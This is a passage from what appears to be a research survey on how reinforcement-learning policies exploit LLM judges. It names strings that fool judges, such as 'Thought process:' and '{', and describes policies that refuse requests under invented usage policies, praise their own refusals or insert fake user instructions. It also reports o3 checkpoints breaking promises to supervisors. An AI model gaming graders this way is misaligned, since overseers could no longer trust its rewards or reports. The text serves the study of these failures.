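The stronger judges almost never accepted empty answers on some datasets but did so more often on others. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted fewer than 1 per cent of them on Multi-subject RLVR but more than a quarter on AIME, while o1 had its lowest acceptance rate on AIME and its highest on GSM8K. A developer who tested either judge on only one dataset could have misjudged how often it accepts empty answers.

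Averaging across the ten empty answers can also hide a serious flaw. On AIME, General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" for 87.0 per cent of questions and a blank space for 50.5 per cent, but each of the other eight for at most 5.7 per cent. A policy needs only one answer that works, though it must first produce that answer.

Blocking the ten phrases would not solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues searched about 1.5 million short texts for phrases similar to the English ones and tried six of the matches on GPT-4o. The model accepted "Let's do this step by step." as an answer to half of the GSM8K questions.

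### Why a reference answer may not help

Suppose the question is how many minutes pass between 09:40 and 13:05, the reference answer is 205, and the policy's answer is "Thought process:". A judge may solve the problem itself, get 205, compare that result with the reference, and reply YES without checking the policy's answer. Zhao and colleagues noticed that Claude 4 sometimes did this. They conjecture that the same tendency explains the high false-positive rates of large judges in general.

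As a partial test, Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, so that the judge had nothing to solve. Qwen2.5 72B's average false-positive rate fell from 87.6 per cent to zero on GSM8K, from 54.0 to zero on AIME, and from 78.7 to 2.8 on MATH. On NaturalReasoning it fell only from 62.3 to 50.1, so most of the errors there must have another cause. They recommend leaving out the question for mathematics but warn against doing so more widely, since a judge often needs the question to tell whether two open-ended answers are equivalent.

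Even in mathematics, removing the question doesn't always stop a judge from accepting empty answers. In Zhao and colleagues' test without the question, Qwen2.5 7B accepted "Thought process:" on 12 per cent of MATH problems. In Lyu and colleagues' test, also without the question, the same model accepted the same words on 86 per cent of 471 mathematics problems. The two prompts were worded differently, which is probably the main reason for the gap. A judge can't solve a question it hasn't seen, so the conjecture doesn't explain the higher figure.

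Written reasoning gives a judge more room to solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues asked four judges to reason step by step, sampled five verdicts for each answer and took the majority. The average false-positive rates changed as follows:

| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.8 → 87.6 | 22.1 → 51.6 | 3.9 → 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 87.6 → 95.5 | 78.7 → 81.0 | 54.0 → 38.1 |
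| Llama 3 8B | 79.1 → 77.9 | 85.6 → 42.5 | 82.0 → 7.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.4 → 96.7 | 87.7 → 82.8 | 89.1 → 57.4 |

With reasoning, all four judges accepted the most empty answers on the easiest problems and the fewest on the hardest. The conjecture predicts this, because a judge that can't solve a problem won't arrive at the reference answer. Without reasoning, the pattern is less clear. Llama 3 70B accepted slightly more empty answers on AIME than on GSM8K, and Claude 4 Sonnet accepted many more, even though Claude was the model that Zhao and colleagues had seen solving problems itself.

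On the two broader datasets, reasoning and voting reduced false positives for every judge except Qwen2.5 7B. The experiment changed both at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Voting alone reduces false positives when a judge rejects an empty answer in most samples, but increases them when it accepts the answer in most samples. With five independent samples, a 20 per cent chance of acceptance per sample falls to 6 per cent under majority voting, while an 80 per cent chance rises to 94 per cent.

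The most direct evidence for the conjecture comes from a judge's written reasoning. Li and colleagues trained policies against General-Verifier in five runs, and all five collapsed. When a policy's answer stopped early or contained no result, the verifier supplied an answer in its own reasoning and then approved the policy's response. General-Verifier's standard prompt includes an instruction not to solve the question.

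Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, provide indirect support. They replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade strictly against the new references. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5 to 49.8 per cent when the new reference was a random answer of the same type, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6 to 95.3 per cent. Asking GPT-4o to reason first made its drop larger. When the wrong reference matched what the judge believed, accuracy hardly changed. The judges were evidently relying on their own knowledge instead of the reference. But their typical error was to reject an answer that matched the reference, and the study did not test empty answers.

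None of this explains why judges that reply immediately accept a comma as a correct answer. Such a judge outputs whichever of YES or NO scores higher, and nothing in that step requires an answer to be present. The order of the prompt may also matter. In Zhao and colleagues' version, the reference answer comes straight after the policy's, so a judge might read "Solution" followed by 205 as one complete answer, though these experiments don't test that.

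### Larger judges are not always safer

Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that false positives did not fall steadily with size. The smallest model accepted the fewest empty answers, but it was useless as a judge because its agreement with human verdicts was close to chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.10, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). False positives rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

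They suggest that the smallest model rejects anything that looks different from the reference, while slightly larger ones accept anything vaguely similar. Medium-sized models can compare answers properly, and the largest start solving the problems themselves. This account is conjecture, apart from the test without the question. It is also based on one model family, and the two Llama 3 judges had similarly high rates at 8 and 70 billion parameters.

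A small judge can be robust and useful if its developers train it for the task. Lyu and colleagues tested xVerify, a specialised verifier with 0.5 billion parameters, on 14 strings that contained no real answer. It accepted each string on at most 0.4 per cent of problems, and it was still accurate on ordinary answers.

### Training on truncated answers

Zhao and colleagues trained judges to reject answers that begin well and then stop. They started with 160,000 existing examples, each containing a question, a reference answer, a policy's answer and a verdict. They sampled 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o mini solve them step by step, and kept only the first sentence of each solution. A typical one, from a question about donations, includes "we need to find the mode, median, and average". They labelled all 20,000 as wrong, checked that none matched the ten test answers, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5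 models on the combined 180,000 examples to produce judges they call Master-RM.

Multi-sub RM, an earlier judge trained on only the original 160,000 examples, serves as a control for the 7-billion-parameter version.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate (%) | Highest rate (%) | Agreement with humans (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained as a judge | 12.6 | 31.0 | 0.80 |
| Multi-sub RM, 7B | 1.1 | 11.5 | 0.91 |
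| Master-RM, 7B | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.90 |
| Master-RM, 32B | 0.8 | 5.4 | 0.87 |

Five of the paper's authors judged 500 answers, and their majority vote set the human verdict on each. Training on the truncated answers did not noticeably reduce the judge's agreement with these verdicts. On VerifyBench-Hard, a public test of verifiers, the 7-billion-parameter Master-RM scored 84.4 per cent and Multi-sub RM 82.5, so the extra training had not made the judge too quick to reject answers.

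Most of the reduction in false positives seems to have come before the repair. Ordinary judge training may have cut the average rate from 12.6 to 1.1 per cent, although the untrained model also used a different prompt. Qwen2.5 72B Instruct, the judge that had rewarded "Thought Process:" in the collapsed run, labelled the original 160,000 examples. Multi-sub RM learned from those labels without picking up much of that judge's tendency to accept empty answers, probably because few of the training answers were empty.

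The truncated answers helped mainly on NaturalReasoning, where Multi-sub RM still had an average false-positive rate of 5.2 per cent, compared with 0.7 per cent for the smaller Master-RM. The rate for a lone colon fell from 11.0 to 2.9 per cent. The added examples were all sentences, so the improvement generalised from one kind of empty answer to another.

Li and colleagues tested how far this protection extends, using hundreds of short strings that had fooled other models. A judge failed a question if it accepted any of the strings. Master-RM failed 9.6 per cent of MATH questions and Multi-sub RM failed 10.8 per cent, and the difference was just as small on the other three datasets. The 20,000 truncated answers therefore added little protection against strings of other kinds. Both judges were far more robust than general-purpose models, most of which failed more than 90 per cent of questions,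 though Li and colleagues had chosen the strings for their effect on those models.

Variety in the training examples appears to matter more than quantity. Li and colleagues retrained Omni-Judge on 265 strings, mostly of two kinds, and its failure rate on strings from other model families barely changed, going from 30 to 32 per cent. Giving equal weight to nine kinds of string in the same set reduced the rate to 10 per cent. Training only on Zhao and colleagues' ten test answers reduced it to 15 per cent.

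None of these tests shows how Master-RM would respond if a policy had learned to write it long, fluent solutions with wrong results. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, notes that researchers have tested the repair only offline, so its effect on policy training is unknown.

### Judges released in 2026

Lyu and colleagues' November 2026 audit tested two newer open models with prompts that leave out the question. Qwen3.8 27B almost never accepted an empty answer. It accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5 per cent of the problems, "True" on 0.4 per cent, and the other 12 strings on none. Qwen3.6 35B accepted "Thought process:" on 3.2 per cent, but a lone opening bracket, "{", on 84.7 per cent.

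The newer models are much better than Qwen2.5 7B at rejecting the phrase that took over the 2025 run, but one of them still has a flaw just as large. The audit included no proprietary models and tried only one string from each of 14 families. A judge's acceptance rate for that string could differ from its average for the family by up to 67 percentage points, so Qwen3.8 may have flaws that these 14 strings did not reveal.

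## Which flaw a policy finds first

As a judge, Qwen3.6 35B accepts a lone opening bracket as the answer to most mathematics problems, but this does no harm in training until the policy gives that answer. GRPO changes the policy only through the answers the policy samples, so even a large flaw has no effect if the policy never samples an answer that exploits it. Lyu and colleagues used this observation to define a number that developers can calculate before training.

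### Exposure

They define the exposure of a pattern as the number of rewards it can be expected to earn in one training step:

exposure = N × p × FPR

N is the number of answers the policy writes per step, p is the share of the starting policy's answers that show the pattern (the propensity), and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern.

Lyu and colleagues' runs used 256 answers per step, eight for each of 32 prompts. A pattern found in 2 per cent of answers would appear about five times per step, and if the judge accepted it 61 per cent of the time, it would be rewarded about 3.1 times. A pattern found in only 0.6 per cent of answers would be rewarded about 1.4 times per step, even if the judge accepted it 90 per cent of the time. An audit that measured only the judge's acceptance rates would rank the second pattern as the greater danger, although the first would be rewarded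 more than twice as often.

A pattern that is rewarded more than others early on tends to extend its lead, because each reward makes it more common and so brings it more rewards in later steps. If a pattern takes over after a roughly fixed number of rewards, the pattern with the highest exposure should take over first, and doubling a pattern's exposure should halve the time it needs.

### Planting the patterns

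The policy, Qwen2.5 1.5B, almost never produced any of the 14 patterns by itself. Even if a judge had accepted every instance, their combined exposure would have been below 0.03, or less than one reward every 30 steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with strings such as "{", "Thought process:" or a bare claim that the answer was correct.

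Each pattern replaced 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 per cent of the examples. The researchers rotated these shares across three starting policies, so that every pattern had each share once. This changed a pattern's propensity without changing a given judge's false-positive rate for it. Before training, they measured propensity on 4,000 sampled answers and false-positive rates on 471 problems.

Lyu and colleagues did 36 main runs. Of these, 24 covered every combination of four judges, two difficulty levels and the three starting policies. Nine more used three other judges on hard problems, and three control runs had no planted patterns. The judge's verdict was the only reward, and there was no KL penalty. They counted a pattern as exploited when accepted wrong answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

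The policy exploited the judge in 12 runs:

| Predictor | Runs in which it named the first exploited pattern | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's static accuracy | cannot rank patterns | 0.379 |

AUROC is the probability that a predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen exploited pattern than to a randomly chosen unexploited one, so guessing would give 0.5. The values here cover the 24 runs with the first four judges. The false-positive rate does well on this measure, probably because judges rejected many of the patterns almost every time, and those are easy to rule out. It is much less useful for predicting which of the patterns a judge often accepts will be exploited. Low static accuracy predicted exploitation worse than guessing would.

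In five of the 12 runs, the policy first exploited a pattern that had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity. In the main runs, policies never exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92. In eight of the nine runs with the other three judges, that threshold, which was set on the first four judges, correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur.

Exposure also predicted when the policy first exploited a pattern. The fitted step was about 281 / exposure^1.03, close to the expected inverse relationship. At an exposure of 3.1, the policy would first exploit the pattern at around step 88.

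### Fewer planted patterns

The planted strings made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data, far more than a developer would probably leave in by accident. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six more experiments with only two planted patterns, which together made up 3 to 3.8 per cent of the data. They chose pairs that exposure ranked in a different order from either the false-positive rate or the propensity. The table shows one of the two runs for each pair.

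| Judge | Pattern | Produced | Accepted | Exposure | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Claim of authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.33 | Yes |
| | Unsupported explanation | 0.6% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
| Qwen2.5 7B | "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.33 | Yes |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.46 | No |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Unsupported explanation | 1.4% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes |
| | Fake system notice | 1.9% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

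Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy exploited first in all six runs. The false-positive rate would have given the wrong prediction for the first two pairs, and propensity would have given the wrong one for the third. The timing predictions were less precise. Exploitation always began within the predicted 90 per cent window, but after only 62 to 73 per cent of the predicted number of steps.

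In four other runs, Lyu and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment but added a rule that rejected one pattern. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first in three of these runs, while the false-positive rate predicted it in none. Blocking the pattern that the policy had originally exploited delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in another, because the policy switched to a different pattern.

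A policy can replace its first exploit with another later in training. In three of the four runs with the first two pairs, the policy began to exploit the second pattern 10 to 130 steps after the first, and by step 300 the second had replaced the first. Early in training, a pattern is scored mainly against ordinary answers, many of which the judge rejects. Once the claim of authority fills most of a group, the average acceptance rate approaches 61 per cent, and an unsupported explanation, which the judge accepts 90 per cent of the time, scores above average. The false-positive rate therefore matters more later in training, provided the policy still samples the pattern. In the remaining run, the unsupported explanation had disappeared from the policy's answers, so it could not replace the claim of authority.

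### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

The policy exploited the judge in 12 main runs, all on hard problems, which the original policy solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it solved five to seven times in eight, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread. Twelve pairs of runs differed only in the set of problems. In seven of these pairs, the policy exploited the judge only on the hard problems, and the reverse happened in none.

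The explanation lies in how GRPO calculates advantages. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers in a group, and the standard deviation is computed by dividing by seven, an accepted answer has the advantage

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

and a rejected one has −√(7q / (8(1 − q))). Consider a pattern that the judge accepts 61 per cent of the time:

| Share of the group accepted | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected | Average for the pattern |
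|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 2.47 | −0.35 | +1.37 |
| 3/4 | 0.54 | −1.62 | −0.30 |

On the hard prompt, the accepted exploit is the only success in its group and gets a large push. On the easy prompt, most answers succeed, so an accepted exploit gains little and a rejected one loses a lot. The average is negative, and training should make the pattern rarer. (The last column treats the group's acceptance rate as fixed.)

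The contrast in the experiments was smaller. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19 to 23 per cent of answers to hard problems and 61 to 67 per cent of answers to easy ones, so an accepted exploit was worth about 2.6 times as much on hard problems. The judges accepted the same share of exploits, 14.7 per cent, on both sets of problems.

Exposure counts rewards but ignores what each is worth. Lyu and colleagues therefore also tested a score that compares the pattern's acceptance rate with q₀, the judge's average acceptance rate for the starting policy's answers:

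p × (FPR − q₀) / √(q₀(1 − q₀))

Its AUROC was 0.993, mainly because it gave lower scores to the patterns that failed to spread on easy problems. It also helps explain the one wrong prediction in the runs with a blocked pattern. The judge accepted the predicted winner 30 per cent of the time, barely more than the 26 per cent for an average answer.

The two sets of problems also came from different mixes of sources, and no run used a single source. Dr. GRPO, which omits the division by the standard deviation, would narrow the gap between hard and easy problems, but an accepted exploit would still have an advantage of about 0.8 on hard problems, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 on easy ones.

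### What exposure leaves out

These results come from one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, trained for 300 steps on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. A larger policy might find flaws outside the 14 known families. The evidence that planting more examples causes more exploitation is also limited. With the first four judges, the policy exploited none of the 112 patterns planted at 0.3 per cent, two of 112 at 1.2 per cent and seven of 112 at 4.0 per cent. This trend was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056).

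Without planted patterns, there was no exploitation. At the policy's natural exposure, the timing formula predicts the first exploit after more than 10,000 training steps, though this is far outside the range of the data. Yet policies collapsed into empty answers without planted patterns in the experiments of Zhao, Li and their colleagues. Gupta and Joshi note that the collapses Li and colleagues saw on MATH took hold within about 170 steps. Those policies may have produced empty answers more often from the start, but neither group measured exposure.

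Exposure is also less suited to comparing different training runs. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 runs in which Qwen3 policies of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters learned to exploit loopholes in coding tasks. It defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the policy's answers were hacks. Policies that hacked more often before training did not necessarily have an earlier onset. Onset changed with the order of the prompts, the number of answers per prompt and the learning rate, and varied even between repeats of the same run.

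This is consistent with the ranking by Lyu and colleagues, who compared patterns within a run, under the same training settings. But it means a developer can't use one threshold, such as 1.92, for every training set-up. Deng and colleagues instead fitted a simulator to ten runs of the smaller model. Its predictions of the median onset for the larger model were off by 11.3 per cent on average, compared with 23.5 per cent for an estimate from five actual runs with the same settings.

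Finally, exposure does not measure the damage an exploit does. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained policies on arithmetic with a checker altered to accept any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy opened its answers with it and still did mostly correct arithmetic. When it was "python", the policy wrote code and invented the output. Gupta and Joshi report that the policy solved 85.6 per cent of problems with an accurate checker, 64.3 per cent with "Certainly" and 0.6 per cent with "python".

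Both words earned the same reward, but only "python" led the policy to answer in a way that interfered with the task. Egashira and colleagues also found that training could collapse even when the checker's initial false-positive rate was very low.

### Known biases and dated onsets

Judges in ordinary use have many biases at once, and nobody knows the true quality of an essay or a piece of advice. This makes it hard to tell when a policy starts to exploit a particular bias. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided both problems by adding a known bias to the reward. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores the answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for the prompt. A second judge checks only for a chosen feature, and the policy receives

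reward = rubric score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words (lexical bias), warm closing phrases (tone), praise of the answer itself, and a rigid three-part structure (format). The policy was Qwen3 4B, and Qwen3.5 27B served as both judges. Wang and colleagues tested each bias on VerInstruct, a dataset of instructions with constraints, and on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations.

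They dated the onset of hacking to the first step at which both the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature passed set thresholds. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

They also calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, which is the odds that a successful answer has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. If 30 per cent of successful answers and 45 per cent of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the odds ratio is (0.30/0.70) / (0.45/0.55) = 0.52. A value below 1 means that the feature is more common among unsuccessful answers.

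| Bias | Odds ratio, VerInstruct | Onset step, VerInstruct | Odds ratio, HealthBench | Onset step, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | – | none | 1.02 | 68 |
| Lexical | 1.09 | 116 | 0.91 | 91 |
| Format | 0.86 | 301 | – | none |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each dataset, a higher odds ratio went with an earlier onset. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature often appears in successful answers, training reinforces it along with whatever made those answers succeed. Learning the task makes the policy more likely to use some exploits and less likely to use others, so a measurement of the starting policy can go out of date before any exploit takes hold.

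Six runs are too few to establish the relationship firmly, and it depends on the period measured. Over the first 30 steps, the odds ratio was 1.01 for the format bias on VerInstruct and 0.78 for the lexical bias on HealthBench, yet the policy found the lexical bias 210 steps earlier. The size of the bonus also matters, since raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 for the same lexical bias moved onset from step 133 to step 70.

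The policy never exploited tone on VerInstruct or format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues think these features were too rare in those tasks for the policy to discover them in time. This explanation is consistent with a role for exposure, but they did not test it.

Self-praise, the bias the policy took longest to find, did the most damage. Training on HealthBench without an added bias raised the policy's score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the self-praise bonus, the score fell to 36.1, compared with final scores of 44.4 with the lexical bonus and 43.2 with the tone bonus. Self-praise also did the most harm on VerInstruct. A feature that accompanies failure may be slow to spread and harmful once it does, much as "python" was in the arithmetic experiment.

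### Why the format bias spread slowly

In most runs, the exploit spread quickly after onset. On HealthBench, the share of answers with the lexical feature rose from 20 to 60 per cent in 18 steps. The format feature on VerInstruct spread more slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 per cent.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the required format was hard for the policy to produce. When they asked the untrained Qwen3 4B for each feature, it produced the format in 66 per cent of attempts, compared with 95 to 100 per cent for the other features. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 barely changed how fast the format spread, which also suggests that the policy's ability was the limit. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain part of that result, because it cancels some of the effect of a larger bonus.

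### Detecting the onset from training logs

Developers don't have a separate bias score, so Wang and colleagues built a detector that works without one. The detector, a language-model agent, receives the prompts, rubrics, answers and total rewards from a training run. It compares early and late answers, hypothesises a shortcut the policy may have learned, counts how often the shortcut appears, and then searches the intermediate steps for the point where it began to spread.

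| Detector | Total error over six runs (steps) | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' agent, with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 0 |
| Claude Code, with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 0 |
| Claude Code, with three Claude models | 269 to 420 | 0 |
| Monitor that judges each sampled step separately | 217 on the three runs it caught | 3 |

The agent was off by an average of 20 steps, and 82 of its 120 total steps of error came from the format run, where the change was gradual. The agent cost about five cents per run. The separate-step monitor probably did badly because a phrase such as "feel free to ask" looks harmless in any one answer and becomes suspicious only when it spreads to most answers.

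All six runs contained hacking, so the test does not measure the agent's false-alarm rate on runs without hacking. Each run had only one added bias. The agent was better at identifying when an exploit began than what the exploit was. On HealthBench, it mislabelled the lexical bias as length inflation, although the evidence it cited included the right phrase.

### Policies that reason about their grader

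In Lyu and colleagues' account, a policy finds a flaw by chance and exploits it again because doing so was rewarded. A more capable policy might instead work out what its grader rewards and write its answers to match. How likely it was to use an exploit would then depend on what it had learned about the grader, and could change before that exploit had ever been rewarded.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested for this kind of dependence. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented articles, memos and other documents. In one set, the automated grader rewarded one style of code and users preferred the opposite. The other set reversed the preferences. The measure is

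grader gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate when the grader prefers the opposite

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The two preferences need to conflict because a model told only about the grader's preference might assume that users share it. The documents described what each party wanted but never showed a model acting on those preferences.

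The method was applied to four checkpoints from an OpenAI o3 training run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during reinforcement learning, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The gaps between those other parties changed comparatively little.

The effect extended to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the task. The figures show how often it broke the promise:

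| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Before this fine-tuning, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate. The main effect of the documents was therefore to make it more honest when they described the grader as rewarding honesty. Its behaviour still depended far more than the early checkpoint's on what the grader supposedly rewarded. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

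Models trained to hack coding tests also had larger gaps. In a test of one coding style, the average gap for gpt-oss-120b rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after this training, while the gap for Kimi K2.5 rose only from 2 to 15 points.

A policy must still produce an exploit before training can reward it, but these experiments cast doubt on measuring propensity only once, before training. If the rate of a behaviour can rise from 9 to 87 per cent because the model has learned something about its grader, the behaviour's exposure can rise almost tenfold while the judge stays the same. Some policies may not need to discover a flaw by chance. The longer paper on the same study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports that o3 checkpoints looked for or read the grader itself in up to a third of samples on some tests.

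Højmark and colleagues did not train policies against a flawed LLM judge, so the effect on exposure is still only inferred. The evidence for the rise during training comes from one run of one model family, and fine-tuning on the documents may have changed more than the models' beliefs about the grader. Repeating Lyu and colleagues' measurements at several checkpoints of a larger reasoning policy would show how quickly its propensities change.

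## Policies trained against reasoning judges

A judge that reasons before grading should be harder to exploit, because it might catch flaws that a judge grading immediately would miss. In March 2026, Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale tested this by training the same policies against reasoning and non-reasoning judges. The larger reasoning judges appeared to prevent reward hacking, according to the reference judge's grades, but the researchers read the best-scoring policy's answers and found that it was refusing ordinary requests and then praising its own refusals.

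### How the experiment worked

The design follows that of Gao and colleagues, with gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as the reference judge. It graded about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9, using its highest reasoning setting. Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters to reproduce the grades.

The non-reasoning judges learned to output a grade immediately. The reasoning judges, which cost more to run and stopped at 8 billion parameters, learned in two stages. They first imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning along with its grades, then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

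1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

where ŝ is the judge's grade, s is the reference judge's grade and 81 is the largest possible squared error. A judge that gives 7 where the reference judge gave 9 earns 0.95, and malformed output earns −1. The second stage mainly reduced malformed output, from between 5 and 10 per cent of cases to less than 1 per cent, so most of the judging skill came from distillation.

Liu and colleagues measured each judge's agreement with the reference judge on 738 other answers, using Krippendorff's alpha:

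α = 1 − D(observed) / D(chance)

For numerical grades, D(observed) is the average squared difference between the two judges' grades, and D(chance) is the average for grades paired at random. The reported agreement score is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

Liu and colleagues then used the trained judges to reward three policies, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B, during up to 1,200 steps of GRPO. At intervals, gpt-oss-120b graded each policy's answers to 1,000 held-out prompts. In the grading prompt, the researchers instructed judges to treat any answer crafted to win a high score as very poor, because their preliminary runs had produced such answers.

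### Non-reasoning judges failed at every size

Most policies trained against non-reasoning judges eventually earned the top grade of 9 from their training judge. The reference judge's grades rose and then fell, and every policy ended up severely reward hacking. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the fall.

Liu and colleagues also tried a KL penalty, but the policy still hacked the judge at all four penalty weights, which ranged from 0.001 to 0.1. They tested only the Llama policy with the 14-billion-parameter judge, so the result may not hold for other pairings.

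*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) found a similar effect of judge size on arithmetic problems, where an answer key can replace a reference judge. The judges saw no reference answer and gave their verdicts immediately. The table shows results for a Qwen2.5 0.5B policy on 200 held-out problems, before training and after 150 steps.

| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were right |
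|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The largest judge limited the damage, but the policy still didn't improve. The judge may not be the cause, since rewarding the same policy for correct answers also brought no detectable gain. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 percentage points when rewarded according to the answer key, and no judge in the study gave it a comparable improvement. Wang's runs lasted 150 to 250 steps, so they do not show whether the 7-billion-parameter judge would have remained effective for 1,200 steps.

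### What the reasoning judges rewarded

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the grades from the training judge and the reference judge rose together. The reference judge's grades climbed slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Liu and colleagues took this acceleration as a sign that the policies had discovered an effective strategy.

The Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter judge used the same strategy in all of the more than 100 answers examined. It refused the request, citing a made-up usage policy that forbade exactly what the user wanted. It then wrote a marker to suggest that the answer had ended, and added comments that called the refusal correct and well explained.

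In the judgement that Liu and colleagues reproduce, gpt-oss-120b repeated the invented policy as if it were real, stated that there was no adversarial content and gave a 9. Rewriting the grading prompt to describe this trick did not help. In the baseline run of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a policy learned the related tactics of inserting comments posing as the judge and declaring problems flawed.

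Liu and colleagues describe only the Llama policy's answers in detail, so the other two policies' grades may have risen for a different reason. Policies trained against the smallest reasoning judge, which has 1.7 billion parameters, did not show the same rise. Their grades from the reference judge still fell, though less than those of policies trained against the non-reasoning judge of the same size.

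### Scores on Arena-Hard-V2

The refusals also worked on a judge that was not used in training. The Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark uses a judge, here GPT-4.1, to compare a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, which is Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing and o3-mini for hard prompts. A score of 50 means the model does as well as the baseline. The scores below include the benchmark's correction for style.

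| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained against a pairwise 8B reasoning judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained against the pointwise 4B reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6 | 60.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 15.5 | 9.2 |

An 8-billion-parameter model scored close to o3, and GPT-4.1 rated its creative writing above GPT-4.1's own. Without the style correction, the policy trained against the pairwise judge scored 99.2 and 97.2, ahead of every other model. The other two policies did not reach this level.

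The policy trained against the pointwise judge did far better on creative writing than on hard prompts. One possible reason is that the benchmark tells the judge to write its own answer before assessing the others on hard prompts, but not on creative writing. A judge that has just answered a question is less likely to believe a usage policy forbids answering it. The two sets also differ in their tasks and baselines, so the scores alone can't confirm this.

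The policy trained against the pairwise judge got around this step by attempting the task and then adding text that looked like further instructions from the user, with requirements its answer already met. In the example Liu and colleagues show, GPT-4.1 wrote its own answer to fit the added requirements and then marked the other model down for ignoring them. Having the judge write an answer first gives little protection if it has already accepted the added requirements as part of the question.

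### What happened when the judge changed

Liu and colleagues varied the judges to find out which features mattered.

The reasoning judges trained with reinforcement learning alone, without distillation, learned from gpt-oss-120b's grades but not from its reasoning. Policies trained against these judges hacked them much as other policies had hacked the non-reasoning judges.

They also gave a 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge a rubric for each prompt, written by the reference judge, gpt-oss-120b. The smaller judge used the rubrics both when it learned to grade and when it rewarded policies. The rubrics improved its agreement with the reference judge, but the policies still hacked the reward.

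Shorter reasoning by the judge weakened the effect. Liu and colleagues distilled 8-billion-parameter judges from gpt-oss-120b at its lower reasoning settings. These judges wrote an average of 43 or 200 tokens before grading, compared with 982 for the original. Reward hacking was worse with the 43-token judge. Policies trained against the 200-token judge received higher grades from the reference judge, especially the Qwen2.5 policy, but on average neither shorter-reasoning judge produced policies that scored as well as those trained against the original.

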